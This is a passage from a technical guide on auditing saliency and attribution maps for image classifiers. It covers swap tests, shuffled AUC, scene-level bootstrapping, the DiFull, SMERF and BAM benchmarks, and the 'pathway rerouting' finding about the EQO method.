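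$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(s_{ii} - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} s_{ij}\right)$$

The score can be the overlap with a mask or the fall in the logit in a deletion test. The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Map 1 | Map 2 | Map 3 | Map 4 | Own map minus average of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | **0.70** | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Image 2 | 0.50 | **0.60** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
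| Image 3 | 0.20 | 0.30 | **0.40** | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Image 4 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | **0.30** | 0.00 |

The images score 0.50 on average with their own maps and 0.35 with other images' maps, so $\Delta$ is 0.15. Shuffling the maps would therefore leave 70% of the method's score. A method that returns the same centre blob for every image might also score 0.50 on these images, but its $\Delta$ would be exactly zero.

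An overlap score takes almost no computation once the masks exist. A deletion test takes more, because the model has to process every image again for every map. With 100 images, each tested with all 100 maps at six deletion steps, the model has to run 60,000 times. Testing each image with only its own map and five random maps from other images reduces this to 3,600.

A small swap difference is a fault only if the evidence differs between the images, so it helps to include images whose evidence is known to be in different places. It also helps to swap maps between images with the same predicted class, since a method might distinguish dogs from cars but give every dog the same map.

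An edge drawing can also pass this test, because the outlines in a photograph usually fit the object in it better than outlines from another photograph do. The auditor should therefore calculate the edge drawing's swap difference as well and require the method to beat it.

The table also works with targets in place of images. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, we can separately delete the regions marked by the "cat" map and those marked by the "dog" map, and measure how much the "cat" logit drops each time. If the two maps are the same, the difference between the two drops is zero. An edge drawing fails this test because it doesn't depend on the target.

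The swap test combines published deletion and overlap scores with a control from research on human gaze. In that field, a saliency map predicts where people will look in a picture. People often look at the middle, so a central blob is a good prediction for almost any picture.

A common score in gaze research is the AUC, the probability that the map gives a higher value to a place people looked at than to a random place in the same picture. The shuffled AUC replaces the random places with places where people looked in *other* pictures. Those are mostly near the middle as well, so marking the middle no longer helps. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, compared several simple predictions on 300 photographs, each viewed by 39 people:

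| Prediction | AUC | Shuffled AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Central blob | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Gaze map from another photograph | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Gaze of one person who saw the photograph | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Estimated limit with infinitely many viewers | 0.92 | 0.81 |

The blob's ordinary AUC is almost as high as that of a person who looked at the photograph. Its shuffled AUC is at chance level, clearly below the person's. The closest precedent for the swap test is what Bylinskii and colleagues call a permutation control, which is the gaze map from another photograph. Even this map scores above chance on the ordinary AUC.

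The shuffled AUC penalises maps for marking the middle of the frame. The swap test has a similar drawback. If a video classifier relies on hands near the middle of the frame, the method gets little credit for marking them, because the borrowed maps mark the same place. The original score should therefore appear next to the swap difference.

### Count scenes instead of images

Each of these scores needs a confidence interval that reflects the number of independent scenes. Four edits of one photograph share a background, a subject and usually a composition. If a map does well on one, it will probably do well on the others, so four edits provide less information than four unrelated photographs.

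If there are $k$ images of each scene and their scores have a correlation of $r$, the variance of the average is larger than for independent images by a factor of

$$1 + (k - 1)r$$

For 100 scenes with four images each and a correlation of 0.5 between images of the same scene, the variance is 2.5 times what it would be if all the images were independent. The 400 images give only as much information as 160 independent ones, and the correct interval is about 1.6 times as wide as one that ignores the correlation.

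The simplest solution is a bootstrap. Draw 100 scenes at random from the 100 available, allowing repeats, and include all of a scene's images each time it is drawn. Calculate the score, repeat this a few thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

Honegger's 28.7 million pairwise comparisons came from only 5,355 houses, so they are far less informative than 28.7 million independent comparisons would be. For the swap test, the bootstrap should resample whole scenes and then rebuild the table. Borrowed maps should always come from a different scene from the image's own. Otherwise, an image may receive a near copy of its own map, which would make the swap difference too small.

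### Networks and images with known evidence

The tests so far compare maps with each other or with the model's output. Testing whether a map marks the right place requires defining that place. BlockMNIST defines it by placing the digit at a known position, and DiFull by cutting connections inside the network.

*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele) starts from an older test that arranges photographs of different classes in a grid and checks whether the map for a class marks the right photograph. But if two photographs show dogs of different breeds, the features of one dog can raise the logit for the other breed, so a map that marks both dogs may be correct.

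DiFull avoids this by passing each photograph through the network separately and giving each its own output. Only the top left photograph can affect the top left output. The localisation score is the share of the map's positive scores in the correct photograph:

$$L = \frac{\text{positive scores in the correct photograph}}{\text{positive scores in the whole grid}}$$

A perfect map scores 1, and a uniform map scores 0.25 in a two-by-two grid. The bottom right photograph always shows the same class as the top left one, so a method that marks a certain breed of dog wherever it appears will score about 0.5, even though the second dog can't have influenced the output.

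Rao and colleagues tested eleven methods on VGG11 and ResNet18, using grids of photographs that the networks had each classified with at least 99% confidence. Some methods wrongly marked photographs that had no connection to the output. Under Grad-CAM's formula, this can happen if the software averages the gradients over the whole grid and applies the same weights everywhere. A dog in a disconnected photograph then gets a high score because it activates the same feature maps as a dog in a connected one.

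They also found that the differences between some methods nearly disappeared when all the methods were applied at the same layer. Grad-CAM is usually applied at the last convolutional layer, so it explains only a small part of the network, while most gradient methods explain all of it. A ranking that ignores this partly reflects the choice of layer.

DiFull can miss collapse across targets. Guided backpropagation will pass the test even though its maps barely depend on the class, because it sends values back only along existing connections and so can't mark a disconnected photograph. The test shows whether a method marks the right photograph, but not whether it marks the right part of it.

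Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, control the evidence through the training data instead. Their benchmark, SMERF, uses black images of 64 by 64 pixels with up to three white objects in random places: a letter A or B, a large box and a small box. There are twelve possible combinations. The researchers choose a rule, label the images accordingly and train a network. One of the rules is:

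- If both boxes are present, the answer is 1.
- If only the large box is present, the answer is 0.
- If there is no large box, the answer is 0 for the letter A and 1 for B.

They then test the network on new images of every combination the rule covers. Some combinations differ in only one object, which lets them check whether that object changes the network's answer. This is stronger evidence than high overall accuracy, which a network can sometimes reach without using everything its designers intended.

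They compared ten attribution methods under seven rules. To pass, a method's maps had to have an average overlap above 0.5 with the correct objects, measured as the area shared by the map and the objects divided by the total area they cover together. When the network relied on a single object, most methods did reasonably well on average, though all of them failed badly in some cases. When it relied on several objects, as in the rule above, none reached 0.5. The maps of networks that followed different rules also became hard to tell apart by eye, so an auditor could not have used them to find out which rule a network followed.

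The results were similar with AlexNet and VGG16, and the worst cases got worse with natural backgrounds. Kim and colleagues confirmed Shah and colleagues' finding that adversarial training helps the gradient when the network relies on one object, but the failures under the more complicated rules remained.

A similar test should score each object separately. The large box covers 100 pixels and the small one 16. If both matter, a map that marks the large box perfectly and misses the small one has a combined overlap of 100/116, or 0.86, which looks like a clear pass. Some answers also depend on an object's absence. If a network answers 0 because the small box is missing, a map has no object to mark.

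Kim and colleagues also describe BAM, an earlier benchmark by Yang and Kim (2019) that pastes an object from one photograph onto the background of another. A researcher can train one network to name the object and another to name the background, then compare their maps of the same picture. If both networks have learned their task from the intended region, the bright areas should be in different places, whereas an edge drawing would be the same for both. BAM's images look more natural than SMERF's, but BAM tests only reliance on a single part of the image. The SMERF results roughly agree with BAM's on that question.

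All three benchmarks test a method on a particular kind of network or image, and the results may not hold for the model the auditor has to examine. A method that fails on two white boxes doesn't deserve much trust on X-rays, but one that passes may still fail there.

### A good score by a different route

A map can score well on a test of the model's output without showing how the model reached its original prediction. Zhang and McMillan (2025) demonstrate this in *Beyond Output Faithfulness* with the insertion test, the reverse of a deletion test. The insertion test adds pixels to a blank image, highest-ranked first, and averages the probability of the class along the way. Their method, EQO, adjusts a map directly to maximise this score. On ImageNet photographs with VGG16, EQO scored 0.729, while no established method in the comparison scored above 0.487.

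They then checked whether the score depended on the same channels as the original prediction:

1. On the original image, they switched off channels near the end of the network one at a time, always choosing the one that lowered the probability of the class most, until the probability had fallen below half its original value.
2. They repeated the insertion test with those channels still switched off.
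3. They divided the new insertion score by the old one and called the ratio $\rho$.

If a map depends on the original channels, $\rho$ should be low. EQO kept about four fifths of its score:

| Share of the insertion score that remained | VGG16 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| EQO | 0.793 | 0.822 |
| Other methods in the main comparison | 0.357 to 0.424 | 0.382 to 0.458 |

When Zhang and McMillan switched off the same number of channels at random, about 99.5% of the score remained for every method, so the large losses in the second row came from removing those particular channels. They call EQO's behaviour "pathway rerouting" because the network reaches the same class through other channels when it is given the partly blank images.

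Even when Zhang and McMillan started EQO from a completely black image, it made VGG16 predict the requested class for 94.7% of targets and ResNet50 for 97.1%. The patterns EQO creates can therefore determine a network's prediction without a photograph.

This is a reason to be careful with any method optimised for the test it passes. Such a method may also pass a swap test, since it fits each map to its own image. A deletion test would have raised some suspicion about EQO, which did worse on it than any other method in the ImageNet comparison.

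The ratio $\rho$ is better for comparing methods than for deciding whether a single method is acceptable. Zhang and McMillan give no threshold above which a map counts as misleading, and switching off channels can put a network into states that never occur normally. In a version for a small vision transformer, EQO scored 0.453 and AttnLRP, an established method, scored 0.467, so the ratio no longer separated them. The black-image test still separated them, and EQO produced the requested class for 99.5% of targets.

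### Which test finds which fault

"Partly" means that the test finds the fault only in some cases or only in comparison with a suitable control.

| Test | Empty maps | Same map for images with different evidence | Same map for different targets | Map follows the image's edges, not the model | High score by a different route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting empty maps | yes | no | no | no | no |
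| Spread around the mean map | no | partly | no | no | no |
| Separability rate, all pairs | partly | partly | no | no | no |
| Separability rate, both kinds of pairs | partly | yes | no | yes | no |
| Consistency | no | partly | no | partly | no |
| Swap test between images | partly | yes | no | partly | no |
| Swap test between targets, random-logit test | partly | no | yes | yes | no |
| Randomising the model's weights | no | no | partly | yes | no |
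| DiFull | partly | partly | partly | yes | no |
| SMERF and BAM | partly | yes | no | yes | no |
| Insertion with the original channels removed | no | no | no | no | yes |
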